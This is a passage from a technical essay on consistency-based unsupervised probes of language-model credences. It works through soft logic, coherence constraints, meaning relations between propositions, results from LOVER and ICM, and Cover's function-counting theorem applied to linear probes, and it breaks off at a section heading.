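
One way to write the loss is with soft logic, which replaces each logical connective with a formula that computes the value of a compound, between 0 and 1, from the values of its parts. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, used it for models that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, for example, then P must contradict Z. A model that scored about 90% on a standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the unlabelled cases where it applied. Training with losses built from such rules sharply reduced the violations, and models trained this way on 1% of the labels were much more consistent than ordinary models trained on all of them.

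Soft logic comes in several versions. Here are the formulas that Li and colleagues list, with a = c(A) = 0.9 and b = c(B) = 0.2:

| Sentence | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Coherent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ab = 0.18 | min(a, b) = 0.2 | max(0, a + b − 1) = 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| A or B | a + b − ab = 0.92 | max(a, b) = 0.9 | min(1, a + b) = 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| if A then B | min(1, b/a) = 0.22 | 1 if b ≥ a, otherwise b = 0.2 | min(1, 1 − a + b) = 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

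No column is coherent as a whole, although every entry is within the coherent range for its own sentence. The product version gives "A and B" 0.18, so coherence requires 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28 for "if A then B", but the product version gives 0.22. For the same conditional, the Gödel version gives 0.2 where coherence requires 0.3, and the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.3 where coherence requires 0.2. A probe that fitted any of these sets of formulas perfectly would therefore have incoherent credences.

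No formula can always give the correct credence for a conjunction from the credences of its two parts alone. Suppose A has a credence of 0.5, so "not A" also has 0.5. "A and A" is equivalent to A and should have 0.5, while "A and not A" is a contradiction and should have 0. The two parts have credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any such formula would give both conjunctions the same value.

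The product rule, c(A and B) = c(A) · c(B), holds for credences only when A and B are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning one would not change the credence in the other. It is probably the most tempting rule, because it is correct for truth values and easy to differentiate. But logical independence does not imply probabilistic independence. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "The Australian parliament meets in Canberra" are logically independent, since a parliament can meet outside the capital, as the Dutch one does. A model that is unsure about both might still reasonably give each of them 0.5 and their conjunction 0.45. The product rule would require 0.25, and would add (0.45 − 0.25)² = 0.04 to the loss. Applied to "A and A", it requires c(A) = c(A)², which only 0 and 1 satisfy, so it also pushes the probe towards certainty.

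The linear rules avoid these assumptions. For two atoms and the three compounds in the table, the loss terms are

[c(A or B) − c(A) − c(B) + c(A and B)]²

[c(if A then B) − 1 + c(A) − c(A and B)]²

max{0, c(A and B) − c(A)}²

max{0, c(A and B) − c(B)}²

max{0, c(A) + c(B) − 1 − c(A and B)}²

The last three terms are zero as long as the conjunction's credence stays within its bounds. They allow 0.45 for the conjunction of the two sentences about Canberra, and 0.5 for "A and A" when A is at 0.5. They also allow a lower value for "A and A", so the designer still needs a term that requires equivalent sentences to have equal credences.

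Checking atoms in pairs is not always enough. Suppose A, B and C each have 0.5, and the conjunctions "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" each have 0. Every pair passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But if no two of the three can be true together, their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, and here they sum to 1.5. Ruling this out takes a further inequality:

c(A) + c(B) + c(C) − c(A and B) − c(A and C) − c(B and C) ≤ 1

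Hess and Levine show how to characterise all the inequalities that coherent credences in a given set of sentences must satisfy. They also describe a loss that doesn't require listing these inequalities, which is the distance from the probe's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Computing it means searching for the probability distribution over valuations whose credences are closest to the probe's. With 20 atoms there are more than a million valuations, so in practice a designer would compute the loss for small groups of related sentences.

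The CCS consistency loss is twice the squared distance from a contrast pair to the nearest coherent pair. In the contrast pair with values of 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 0.1 too high. The nearest coherent pair subtracts half of the excess from each value, giving 0.85 and 0.15. The squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so the consistency loss is 0.01. CCS also uses 0.85, as its averaged estimate, to answer the question. CCS therefore already moves each pair to the nearest coherent credences, and Hess and Levine extend the idea to larger sets of sentences.

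They also consider measuring the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives more weight to an error near 0 or 1 than to an error of the same size near 0.5. For a contrast pair with a small inconsistency, the loss is approximately

[c(x+) + c(x−) − 1]² / ([1 − c(x+) + c(x−)] · [1 + c(x+) − c(x−)])

This gives 0.0196 for the pair at 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.0101 for a pair at 0.6 and 0.5, although both pairs sum to 1.1.

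The same distance can compare probes on several layers or on several phrasings of a sentence. Hess and Levine suggest that a large remaining distance may mean that the model has no beliefs about the claims, or that the probes have missed its beliefs.

### One half everywhere, and the confidence term

A probe that gives 0.5 to every sentence satisfies the rule for "not". It also satisfies the bounds on "and", because 0.5 is the highest coherent credence for a conjunction of two atoms at 0.5. It satisfies the rule for "or" because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only the constraints for "and" and "or" were added to CCS, this uninformative probe would still have no consistency loss.

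The rule for "if-then" excludes a credence of 0.5 for every statement, provided the questions also include "A and B". If A, B and "A and B" all have credence 0.5, the model should be certain that A and B are either both true or both false, so "if A then B" should have credence 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, not 0.5. The third condition of the coherence theorem also excludes this assignment, because it requires c(A) to equal c(A and B) + c(A and not B), and 0.5 does not equal 0.5 + 0.5. A tautology in the question set excludes it too if the loss requires tautologies to have credence 1, as does a contradiction if the loss requires contradictions to have credence 0.

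Joyce's version of the axioms requires a tautology to have a higher credence than a contradiction, every other credence to lie between those two, and c(A or B) + c(A and B) to equal c(A) + c(B). Assigning credence one half to every proposition violates only the first requirement.

Excluding it still does not make the probe informative about atoms. The probe can give 0.5 to every atom, 0.25 to every conjunction of two atoms, and 0.75 to every disjunction and every "if-then". These credences are coherent because they are the probabilities that would result if each atom were an independent fair coin toss.

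A confidence term penalises this answer, and there are several ways to write one. Hänni suggests two, though he had not tested either. One requires c(A) · (1 − c(A)) = 0 for every sentence A. The other keeps the original confidence term and replaces the negation rule with max{c(A), c(not A)} = 1. Hess and Levine propose finding the nearest coherent credences, taking the most spread-out distribution that matches them, and penalising its entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is.

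All of these terms are zero when every credence is 0 or 1. If the credences are also coherent, they form a valuation, so all 2^n valuations tie for the best score with a total loss of zero. Changing the weight of the confidence term does not break the tie.

Hess and Levine also point out that a separate confidence term may be unnecessary with Kullback–Leibler divergence. If random noise with variance S² affects the sigmoid's input, the expected incoherence of a contrast pair is about S² · c(1 − c)/2, where c is the probe's target credence. This is 0.125 S² at c = 0.5 and 0.045 S² at both c = 0.1 and c = 0.9, so training would favour confident answers but would not favour correct answers over incorrect ones.

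A confidence term is in some tension with the idea that a probe outputs credences. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has a good, coherent belief, but the confidence term would push the probe away from 50%.

### What coherence improves

Coherence does help fix the numerical scale of the credences. Hänni notes that the CCS constraints still hold if we distort all the values symmetrically around one half, for instance by moving 0.6 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1. The credences in a sentence and its negation still sum to 1. But suppose that A has credence 0.6, "A and B" has 0.4 and "A and not B" has 0.2. These credences are coherent, since 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. After the distortion, the credences in the two conjunctions sum to 0.4, while A has 0.7. The only continuous distortion that preserves every such sum and keeps 1 at 1 is the one that leaves all values unchanged.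 With enough such sentences, a designer can therefore use coherence to check whether a value of 0.7 is exaggerated relative to the probe's other values, which the negation constraint alone does not allow.

The other benefit concerns accuracy, and the idea goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he distinguished two senses of coherence. In the first, a person's credences are coherent if no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. In the second, they are coherent if no rival set of credences is sure to have a lower squared error by some fixed margin. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general result for the second sense. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower total penalty in every possible world, and coherent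 credences have no such rival.

Their theorem covers every proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous penalty that you expect to minimise only by reporting your real credence. Squared error is proper. For example, if your credence is 0.6, you expect a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower your expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

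For squared error, the better credences are simply the nearest coherent ones in the ordinary geometric sense, as *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) also notes. Call the original credences f, the nearest coherent ones g, and the true valuation v. Then

|f − v|² = |f − g|² + |g − v|² + 2(f − g) · (g − v)

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving g slightly towards v would bring it closer to f. The new point would still be coherent, because any weighted average of two coherent sets of credences is coherent, so g would not be the nearest coherent point to f. Replacing f with g therefore reduces the total squared error by at least |f − g|², whichever valuation is true. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends this kind of argument to infinitely many sentences.

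Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.7 to "A and B". This is incoherent, because the conjunction has a higher credence than either atom. The nearest coherent credences make all three equal, at their average of 1.7/3, or about 0.567. The squared errors before and after the move are:

| Which atoms are true | Total before | Total after | Atoms only, before | Atoms only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
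| Both | 0.590 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.376 |
| Only A | 0.990 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| Only B | 0.990 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| Neither | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.500 | 0.642 |

The total error falls in every row, as the theorem guarantees, but the error on the atoms rises in three of the four. If A is the sentence about Canberra and B the one about penguins, the second row is the actual world. There the move slightly increases the probe's combined error on the two atoms, because the high value for the conjunction raises the credence in both and only one of them is true.

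A designer could leave the atoms alone and lower the conjunction to 0.5, which is also coherent. The total error would then be 0.75 in every row. That is lower than the original error in three rows, but higher than the original 0.59 in the row where both atoms are true, so the guarantee no longer holds. A compromise is to weight the sentences differently, as Hess and Levine do for experts with different amounts of information. If an error on an atom counts ten times as much as an error on the conjunction, all three values move to about 0.51, and the weighted total is sure to fall instead. This makes sense if the designer suspects that the language model handles "and" less reliably than simple statements.

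The theorem also compares a probe only with its own corrected version. A probe that gives 0.1 to Canberra, 0.9 to penguins and 0.09 to their conjunction is already coherent, so there is nothing to correct. Its total squared error in the actual world is about 1.63, which is higher than the incoherent probe's 0.99 in the table before correction.

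## Adding relations of meaning between atomic propositions

The counts so far assume that the atoms are logically independent, so that every combination of their truth values is possible. Many natural question sets break this assumption. Consider two sentences:

A: The Eiffel Tower is over 300 metres tall.

B: The Eiffel Tower is over 200 metres tall.

Neither sentence contains a connective, so both are atoms, and the truth tables allow all four combinations of truth values. But A cannot be true while B is false, because anything over 300 metres tall is also over 200. This entailment depends on the meaning of "over" and the order of the numbers, which truth tables don't represent. Adding it as a constraint rules out one of the four combinations, which no rule for a connective can do.

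Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), withdrew his earlier view that atomic propositions can never exclude one another. For example, a point in our visual field cannot be both red and blue at the same time, so the truth-table row where both statements are true must be removed, leaving three rows. He added that nobody can state the rules for removing rows before analysing the phenomena that the sentences describe. Someone who understands the questions given to a probe therefore has to write down the relations between them.

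### Counting the remaining assignments

Research on image classification uses the same kinds of relations. *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015) gives three cases for a pair of labels. "Cat" and "dog" exclude each other, and "puppy" entails "dog". Each of these relations leaves three of the four combinations of truth values. "Carnivore" and "yellow" are unrelated, so all four remain. For larger sets of labels, *Structured Output Learning with Abstention* (2018) defines an assignment as legal if no two exclusive labels are both true and no label is true while something it entails is false.

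Suppose the designer asks whether the Eiffel Tower is over 100 metres tall, over 200, and so on up to 1,000. If these ten atoms were independent, they would have 2^10 = 1,024 consistent assignments. But if the tower is over 300 metres, it is also over 200 and over 100, so a consistent assignment is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s. The run of 1s can have any length from zero to ten, so there are 11 consistent assignments. In general, k ordered thresholds have k + 1 consistent assignments.

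Now suppose the ten atoms are proposed answers to one question, and exactly one is right. Ten assignments remain, one for each answer. If the designer assumed only that no two answers can both be right, 11 would remain, because every answer could be wrong. To rule out that case, the designer must also assume that the right answer is on the list.

| Relation between the atoms | Assignments to k atoms | With k = 10 |
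|---|---|---|
| None | 2^k | 1,024 |
| One atom entails one other | ¾ × 2^k | 768 |
| Ordered thresholds | k + 1 | 11 |
| At most one is true | k + 1 | 11 |
| Exactly one is true | k | 10 |

The relations also exclude some unwanted labelings that the connectives allow. The rule that exactly one answer is right excludes the labeling "every Yes is true" when there are two or more answers. With three or more, it also determines which end of the probe's scale means "true", because flipping every value would make all but one of the answers right. Thresholds determine this too, unless all the threshold propositions have the same value. But they do not exclude "every Yes is true", because every Yes would be true of a tower over 1,000 metres tall.

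Comparisons between objects are another source of relations. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapts CCS to ranking tasks, where a single list supplies many pairwise comparisons. Ten towers give 45 questions of the form "Is this tower taller than that one?", and 2^45 (about 35 trillion) possible assignments of yes or no. If no two towers have the same height, only 3,628,800 of these assignments are consistent, one for each order of the towers. The reverse of the correct order is also consistent, so the designer cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether a probe has found "taller" or "shorter".

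A probe can be accurate on atoms and still do no better than chance at picking the right answer to a question. Suppose exactly one of ten answers is right and a probe marks one at random as true. It picks the right answer 10% of the time. When it picks a wrong one, it still correctly marks eight of the others as false, so on average it gets 82% of the atoms right. The fraction of questions on which the probe picks the right answer is therefore a better measure than its accuracy on atoms.

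For credences, the relations become simple linear conditions. If A entails B, then c(A) cannot exceed c(B), and if exactly one of k answers is right, their credences must sum to 1. The corresponding loss terms are

max{0, c(A) − c(B)}²

[c(A₁) + … + c(Aₖ) − 1]²

With ten thresholds, any sequence of credences that never rises from one threshold to the next is coherent. Such sequences make up only 1/3,628,800 of the volume of the ten-dimensional cube of possible credences, but they include the sequence that assigns 0.5 to every threshold. Requiring the credences in ten answers to sum to 1 rules out a credence of 0.5 in every answer but still allows 0.1 in every answer, which is just as uninformative.

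### Possible states of the world and complete axioms

The relations of meaning remove only assignments that no tower could fit, and the 11 assignments left for the height questions all describe towers that could exist. In the correct one, the tower is over 300 metres and not over 400, but in another it is over 500 and not over 600. If the designer asks the same ten questions about each of ten towers, 11^10 assignments remain, or about 26 billion, because one tower's height does not restrict another's.

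Some sets of sentences have only one possible assignment of truth values. Truth tables treat "7 + 5 = 12" and "7 + 5 = 13" as two atoms and allow all four combinations of values, but the axioms of arithmetic prove the first and refute the second. Hänni notes that if coherent credences in the sentences of a theory are all 0 or 1, the axioms hold in some situation where the sentences have exactly those truth values. If the axioms are complete for the sentences, meaning that they prove or refute each one, the sentences have the same truth values in every situation where the axioms hold, so only one assignment is possible.

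Consistency can therefore, in principle, determine a probe's values on arithmetic. The designer wouldn't need to know the result of a long calculation if the question set included the intermediate steps and the constraints connected them. But this does not help with contingent sentences, which could have been either true or false. If the questions include n independent contingent atoms, 2^n valuations satisfy all the constraints, however many arithmetic sentences are included. The designer could settle the ten threshold questions by adding the height of the Eiffel Tower to the axioms, but this would amount to labelling the questions.

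### Relations as a form of supervision

Meaning relations bring in human knowledge about the questions, even though they are not labels. One way to measure how much is to count the assignments they leave. Labelling six of ten independent atoms would leave 16 assignments, and labelling seven would leave eight. The order of the ten thresholds leaves 11, so by this measure it provides more information than six labels but less than seven.

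The comparison slightly undervalues relations, because the designer can supply them without knowing the answers to the questions. Labeling the height questions requires knowing how tall the tower is, but the relations between them require only knowing that 300 is more than 200, so the designer could supply them even for a building nobody has measured. This matters for a probe meant to answer questions that people cannot. Still, calling the result "unsupervised" leaves out the information the designer supplied, which is part of why it works. *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (2021) uses a more accurate name for this kind of information, "weak indirect supervision".

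Relations can also be wrong, and a wrong relation may exclude the correct labeling. Truth-table rules never do this, because the actual truth values always satisfy them. *Weak Indirect Supervision* gives an example in which "Husky" covers everything in "Canidae", the dog family, "Canidae" covers "Dog", and "Dog" covers "Husky". If we read these as entailments, the three labels must have the same value for every animal. These entailments would penalise a probe that correctly classed a poodle as a dog and not a husky, but not one that applied all three labels to it.

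### LOVER: negation, agreement and one correct answer

In *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present LOVER, a probe for chains of reasoning. Their experiments give some idea of what relations between atomic propositions contribute in practice.

For each question, the language model writes several complete solutions, which the researchers group by final answer. They turn each solution into a contrast pair by adding "This is a true answer." to one copy and "This is a false answer." to the other. The probe is a small network with two hidden layers. Its loss combines the three rules counted earlier: negation, equal values for solutions with the same answer, and exactly one correct answer. For the last rule, the loss takes one solution from each group and requires the values of their "true" versions to sum to 1.

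When Wang and colleagues required only that the answers' values sum to 1, the values tended to become uniform, so they added a term that penalises an even spread to make the probe favour one answer.

Two of the rules are only approximately true. The rule that solutions with the same answer have the same value can fail if "correct" covers the reasoning too, since a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the rule adds little. The rule that exactly one answer is correct fails whenever all the sampled answers are wrong, and the loss then pushes the probe to rate one of them as correct anyway. In support of this rule, Wang and colleagues report that ten samples from a Qwen2.5 model included a correct answer for 91.43% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This figure can't come from the same setting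 as their main results, where a supervised probe on Qwen2.5-7B picks the right answer 92.11% of the time, because no method can pick a right answer more often than the samples include one.

The experiments with LOVER used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The main datasets were GSM8K, iGSM (synthetic arithmetic problems), the yes-no questions from HotpotQA (which draws on Wikipedia) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions). Six other reasoning tasks tested whether the probe transferred to new kinds of problem.

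To choose an answer, LOVER scores each group of solutions by either the sum of the probe's values for them or the highest single value. With sum scoring, its accuracy averaged 3.3 percentage points higher than that of majority voting, which picks the answer that the most solutions reach. The paper describes sum scoring as the most accurate method in every case, but in its results majority voting did better on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, at 83.41% against 82.75%.

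### What the rules contribute

Wang and colleagues also trained the probe with each rule removed in turn. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, the accuracies were:

| Training | Sum scoring | Max scoring |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 53.14% | 50.41% |
| Without negation | 51.78% | 34.79% |
| Without same answer, same value | 52.76% | 44.20% |
| Without exactly one answer correct | 49.96% | 38.13% |

Majority voting, which uses no probe, scored 43.82%.

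Wang and colleagues found that without the exactly-one rule, the probe drifts towards giving 1 to every "true" text and 0 to every "false" text, which is the labeling "every Yes is true" again. The other two rules give this labeling zero loss, because each pair has opposite, confident values and all the solutions in a group have the same value. The exactly-one rule penalises it heavily. With four different answers, for example, the values would sum to 4 instead of 1, for a loss of 9.

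If the drift were complete, sum scoring would be the same as majority voting, because each group's score would be the number of solutions in it. But the probe trained without the exactly-one rule is still about 6 points more accurate than voting, so its values must retain some information about which solutions are right. Adding the rule brings another 3 points, so about two-thirds of LOVER's advantage over voting on this dataset is present without it. That part comes from the activations together with the other two rules, and the experiment can't separate these because it removes only one rule at a time. Running the same scoring with an untrained probe would be one way to separate them.

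The rules matter more with max scoring, which doesn't count votes, although an answer with many solutions has more chances to get a high value. With max scoring, removing negation lowers accuracy by nearly 16 points, and removing the exactly-one rule lowers it by about 12. But across the 12 combinations of three models and four datasets in the main results, max scoring averages 59.1% and majority voting 60.3%, so these results don't show that the rules can generally replace voting. Mistral-7B on GSM8K is one of only four combinations where max scoring does better.

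The choice of layer also has a large effect. The results above use layer 20 of Mistral-7B. With activations from layer 25 and all three rules, accuracy under max scoring was 32.16%, lower than the layer-20 probe's accuracy with any one rule missing. The rules and sampled answers were the same, so the difference must come from the activations and what the probe learned from them. Under sum scoring, the same change of layer lowered accuracy by less than one point, because the result depends heavily on the vote count. Choosing a layer by its accuracy also uses labels, even if the training loss does not.

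The same probe reached 61.18% when trained with labels instead of rules. The activations therefore contain more information about which solutions are correct than the probe extracted using the three rules.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a similar result for Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. ICM also uses simple relations, such as that two different answers cannot both be true. Removing these relations made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On a task that asked which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they were essential, because without them the search almost always gave every comparison the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the relations mainly prevent such uniform labelling, and that most of the method's success comes from how well the model can predict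 each label from the others.

An example in their appendix shows how little the relations determine the labels. Two of its four sentences say that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same pair of claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Requiring the sentences in each pair to have opposite truth values leaves four of the 16 possible labelings, including the one that marks lying and cheating as more harmless. ICM rejects that labeling because the pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the opposite one.

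This works only if the model already has the relevant concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, since the model had no reason to judge poems that way. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods, in which "coherence" means the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, not conformity to the axioms of probability. It concludes that the methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data, and it classes the whole procedure, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

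### Training models on rules and known facts

Another line of work changes the language model itself so that its answers follow logical rules. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) combine the rules with known facts. One example rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Three of the four truth assignments to "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal" satisfy this rule, and a model could satisfy it by denying that daffodils are flowers. If the designer also supplies the fact that a daffodil is a flower, only the assignment that makes both sentences true remains.

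The loss is −log of the probability that the rule holds, treating the model's credences in the separate facts as independent. If the model gives 0.9 to "flower" and 0.2 to "mortal", the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. Training can reduce this loss by raising the credence in "mortal" or lowering the credence in "flower", but "flower" is known to be true, which prevents the second change.

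Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on facts and rules from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements about animals, plants and objects. They measured factual accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the true statements without accepting false ones. They also measured how often the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation:

| Training | Factual F1 | Consistency under negation |
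|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Known facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Known facts and "if-then" rules | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Known facts, "if-then" rules and negation | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Training on negation alone made the model more consistent and slightly less factual. (The paper's text describes the change in F1 as a 19% improvement, but the scores in its table go down.) Training on known facts alone did not help either. Calanzone and colleagues saw the same problem with a smaller model, which learned to call almost everything false because about 90% of its training facts were false. Training on facts and "if-then" rules together did much better, even on facts not seen in training, because the rules extend the truth of known facts to their consequences. But the model trained this way almost never gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, which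 suggests that training for one kind of consistency does not reliably produce another.

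## Working out which labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe computes its values from a weighted sum of the activations, so it may be unable to fit some of the 2^n consistent labelings. The counting argument includes all of them, but a wrong labeling does no harm if the probe cannot fit it. This is probably the best reply to the counting argument, and the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues do not rule it out. If a linear probe could fit only a few of the consistent labelings, including the correct one, the truth tables and the activations might together identify the correct labeling, even though neither would do so alone.

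### Cover's theorem

For CCS, the question of which labelings fit has a simple geometric form. The averaged estimate for a question is above one half exactly when p(x+) is greater than p(x−). The sigmoid is increasing and b is the same for both texts, so this happens when

θ·δ > 0, where δ = φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−)

Each question therefore contributes one vector δ. A linear probe can fit a labeling if some flat surface through the origin separates the vectors of all the "Yes" questions from those of all the "No" questions.

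Thomas Cover counted such labelings in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. The theorem assumes that the N vectors, in d dimensions, are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labelings that fit is then

L(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

The proof adds one vector at a time. A labeling of the first N vectors that a probe can fit extends in two ways if one of the surfaces that produce it passes through the new vector, because tilting that surface slightly can put the new vector on either side. Otherwise the labeling extends in one way. Surfaces that must pass through the new vector have one fewer degree of freedom, so they produce L(N, d − 1) labelings of the first N vectors. Therefore L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1), and the formula follows from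 this recurrence and L(1, d) = 2.

Three vectors in a plane, for example, allow 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the eight labelings. If the third vector is the sum of the other two, the missing labelings are the one where the first two are positive and the third negative, and its opposite. Linear relations between vectors always exclude labelings in this way. The normalisation in CCS makes the δ vectors sum to zero, which is one such relation. A linear probe therefore can't assign "Yes" to every question it was normalised on, although it can assign "Yes" to all but one.

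When N is at most d, a linear probe can fit every labeling, and when N is 2d, it can fit exactly half. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that in high dimensions, the fraction of labelings that fit approaches a step function, with the step at N = 2d.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so the step comes at 8,192 questions. These are the fractions for several question sets, if the vectors are in general position:

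| Question set | Questions | Labelings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 100 | all |
| 100 atoms, "and" for every pair | 5,050 | all but about 1 in 10^459 |
| 127 atoms, "and" for every pair | 8,128 | 76% |
| 128 atoms, "and" for every pair | 8,256 | 24% |
| 100 atoms, "and" and "or" for every pair | 10,000 | about 1 in 10^73 |
| 100 atoms, "and" for every pair and every three | 166,750 | about 1 in 10^41,850 |

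The table ignores the two labelings that normalisation excludes. With 100 atoms and their pairwise conjunctions, the probe can fit almost every labeling. If the pairwise disjunctions or the conjunctions of three atoms are added, a labeling chosen at random almost never fits. A large enough number of compounds can therefore restrict which labelings the probe can fit, which the truth tables alone gave no reason to expect.

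If the vectors pointed in random directions, each labeling would have the same chance of fitting. In the 10,000-question set, that chance is so small that we would expect none of the 2^100 valuations to fit, including the correct one. If a probe did fit the correct labeling, it would be because of some structure in the activations.

Fitting a large set also determines more of the probe's answers to new questions. By the step in Orhan's proof, the share of fitted labelings that leave the answer to a new question undetermined is L(N, d − 1)/L(N, d). This share is almost 100% with 5,050 questions but only about 2.5% with 166,750.

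These figures concern the probe's answers. A low CCS loss is harder to achieve, because the "Yes" and "No" texts in each pair must be on opposite sides of the surface. If the two texts in a pair had unrelated activations, the step would come at 8,192 texts, or 4,096 questions, and almost no labeling of the 5,050 questions would have a low loss. If their normalised activations were exact opposites, the table would apply unchanged. Real pairs are presumably between these two cases.

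Even so, the theorem does not show that a probe cannot fit the wrong valuations. With 166,750 questions, a probe can fit about 10^8,347 labelings, and there are only about 10^30 valuations, so it could be able to fit all of them. That depends on how the activations of compounds relate to those of their parts, and the assumption of general position rules out any such relation.

### Compounds that average their parts

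In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that general position usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures. They show that the number of dimensions the vectors span then limits the count. If N vectors span only r dimensions, at most L(N, r) labelings fit, however large d is.

Activations for logical expressions seem to be concentrated in this way. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model worked through nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" one step at a time. Two estimates of the dimensionality of its activations stayed around 10 throughout. The activations may span more than ten dimensions, because both measures give little weight to directions with small variation, which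 a probe could still use if its weights were large. But the low estimates make general position a poor description of where most of the variation is.

A toy model shows what could follow. It is an illustration, and no real model works exactly like this. Suppose that the activation of "A and B" is the average of the activations of A and B, plus a vector u that is the same for every "and" sentence. For "A or B", it is the same average plus another fixed vector, w:

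φ(A and B) = ½[φ(A) + φ(B)] + u

φ(A or B) = ½[φ(A) + φ(B)] + w

Let a probe's score for a sentence be θ·φ + b, the number that goes into the sigmoid, so that a positive score means "true". Choose a probe that scores true atoms +1 and false atoms −1, with θ·u = −½ and θ·w = +½. The bias b passes through the average unchanged, so the scores are:

| A | B | Average | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
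| +1 | +1 | +1 | +½ | +1½ |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1½ | −½ |

Every sign matches the truth table. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the values after the sigmoid are all above 0.99 or below 0.01, so the probe also satisfies the confidence term and almost exactly satisfies the rules for credences.

None of this depends on which atoms are true. The designer of a wrong probe could assign +1 and −1 to the atoms by tossing coins. With 100 atoms, the weights must satisfy 102 linear equations, one for each atom and one for each offset. The 9,900 compounds add only the two offset equations, one for "and" and one for "or". With 4,096 weights, a solution exists for all 2^100 valuations as long as the atoms' activations and the two offsets are linearly independent. The same would hold for up to 4,094 atoms, which have more than 16 million such compounds.

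The bound from Häberle and Bölcskei is consistent with this. The 10,000 vectors span at most 102 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit at most about 10^244 of the roughly 10^3,010 labelings. Although this excludes nearly all labelings, a probe can still fit every valuation. The activations therefore exclude only labelings that the truth tables already exclude.

On the same 10,000 questions, the probe can fit all of the valuations in the toy model, but it could fit essentially none of them if the vectors pointed in random directions.

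Some evidence suggests that phrase vectors are at least roughly additive. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tried to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts, using 823,000 phrases from newspaper and other English text. They compared several formulas on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. A weighted sum of the two parts plus a fixed offset usually predicted best, ahead of a small neural network. The right-hand part usually had more weight, such as 20 against 12 in BERT.

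Unequal weights don't solve the probe designer's problem. Scaling the weights 12 and 20 to sum to 1 gives 0.375 and 0.625. With an offset score of −½, "A and B" then scores +0.5 when both atoms are true, −0.75 or −0.25 when one is, and −1.5 when neither is, so the signs are still correct. Whenever both weights are positive, some offset gives the correct signs for "and", and another does for "or".

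Liu and Neubig's results still give only loose support to the toy model. The language models they tested are small and old by current standards, most of the phrases are not logical compounds, and they used a single offset for every kind of phrase. The models' vectors also point in similar directions, which makes any prediction look good, although the weighted sum still did best in most cases after a correction for this.

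Newer work suggests that language models do more than take an average. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined how models process disjunctions that repeat an item. The models tied each occurrence to its own context and were strongly sensitive to order, which a symmetric average would not be. Chun and colleagues found that the true and false cases of a subexpression are easiest to separate just before the model writes its value, and become harder to separate soon afterwards. Fixed averaging gives no reason to expect such a peak. These results concern repeated disjuncts and written-out reasoning, so they don't show how a model represents "Canberra is the capital of Australia and penguins can fly" at its last token.

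### Why negation is harder

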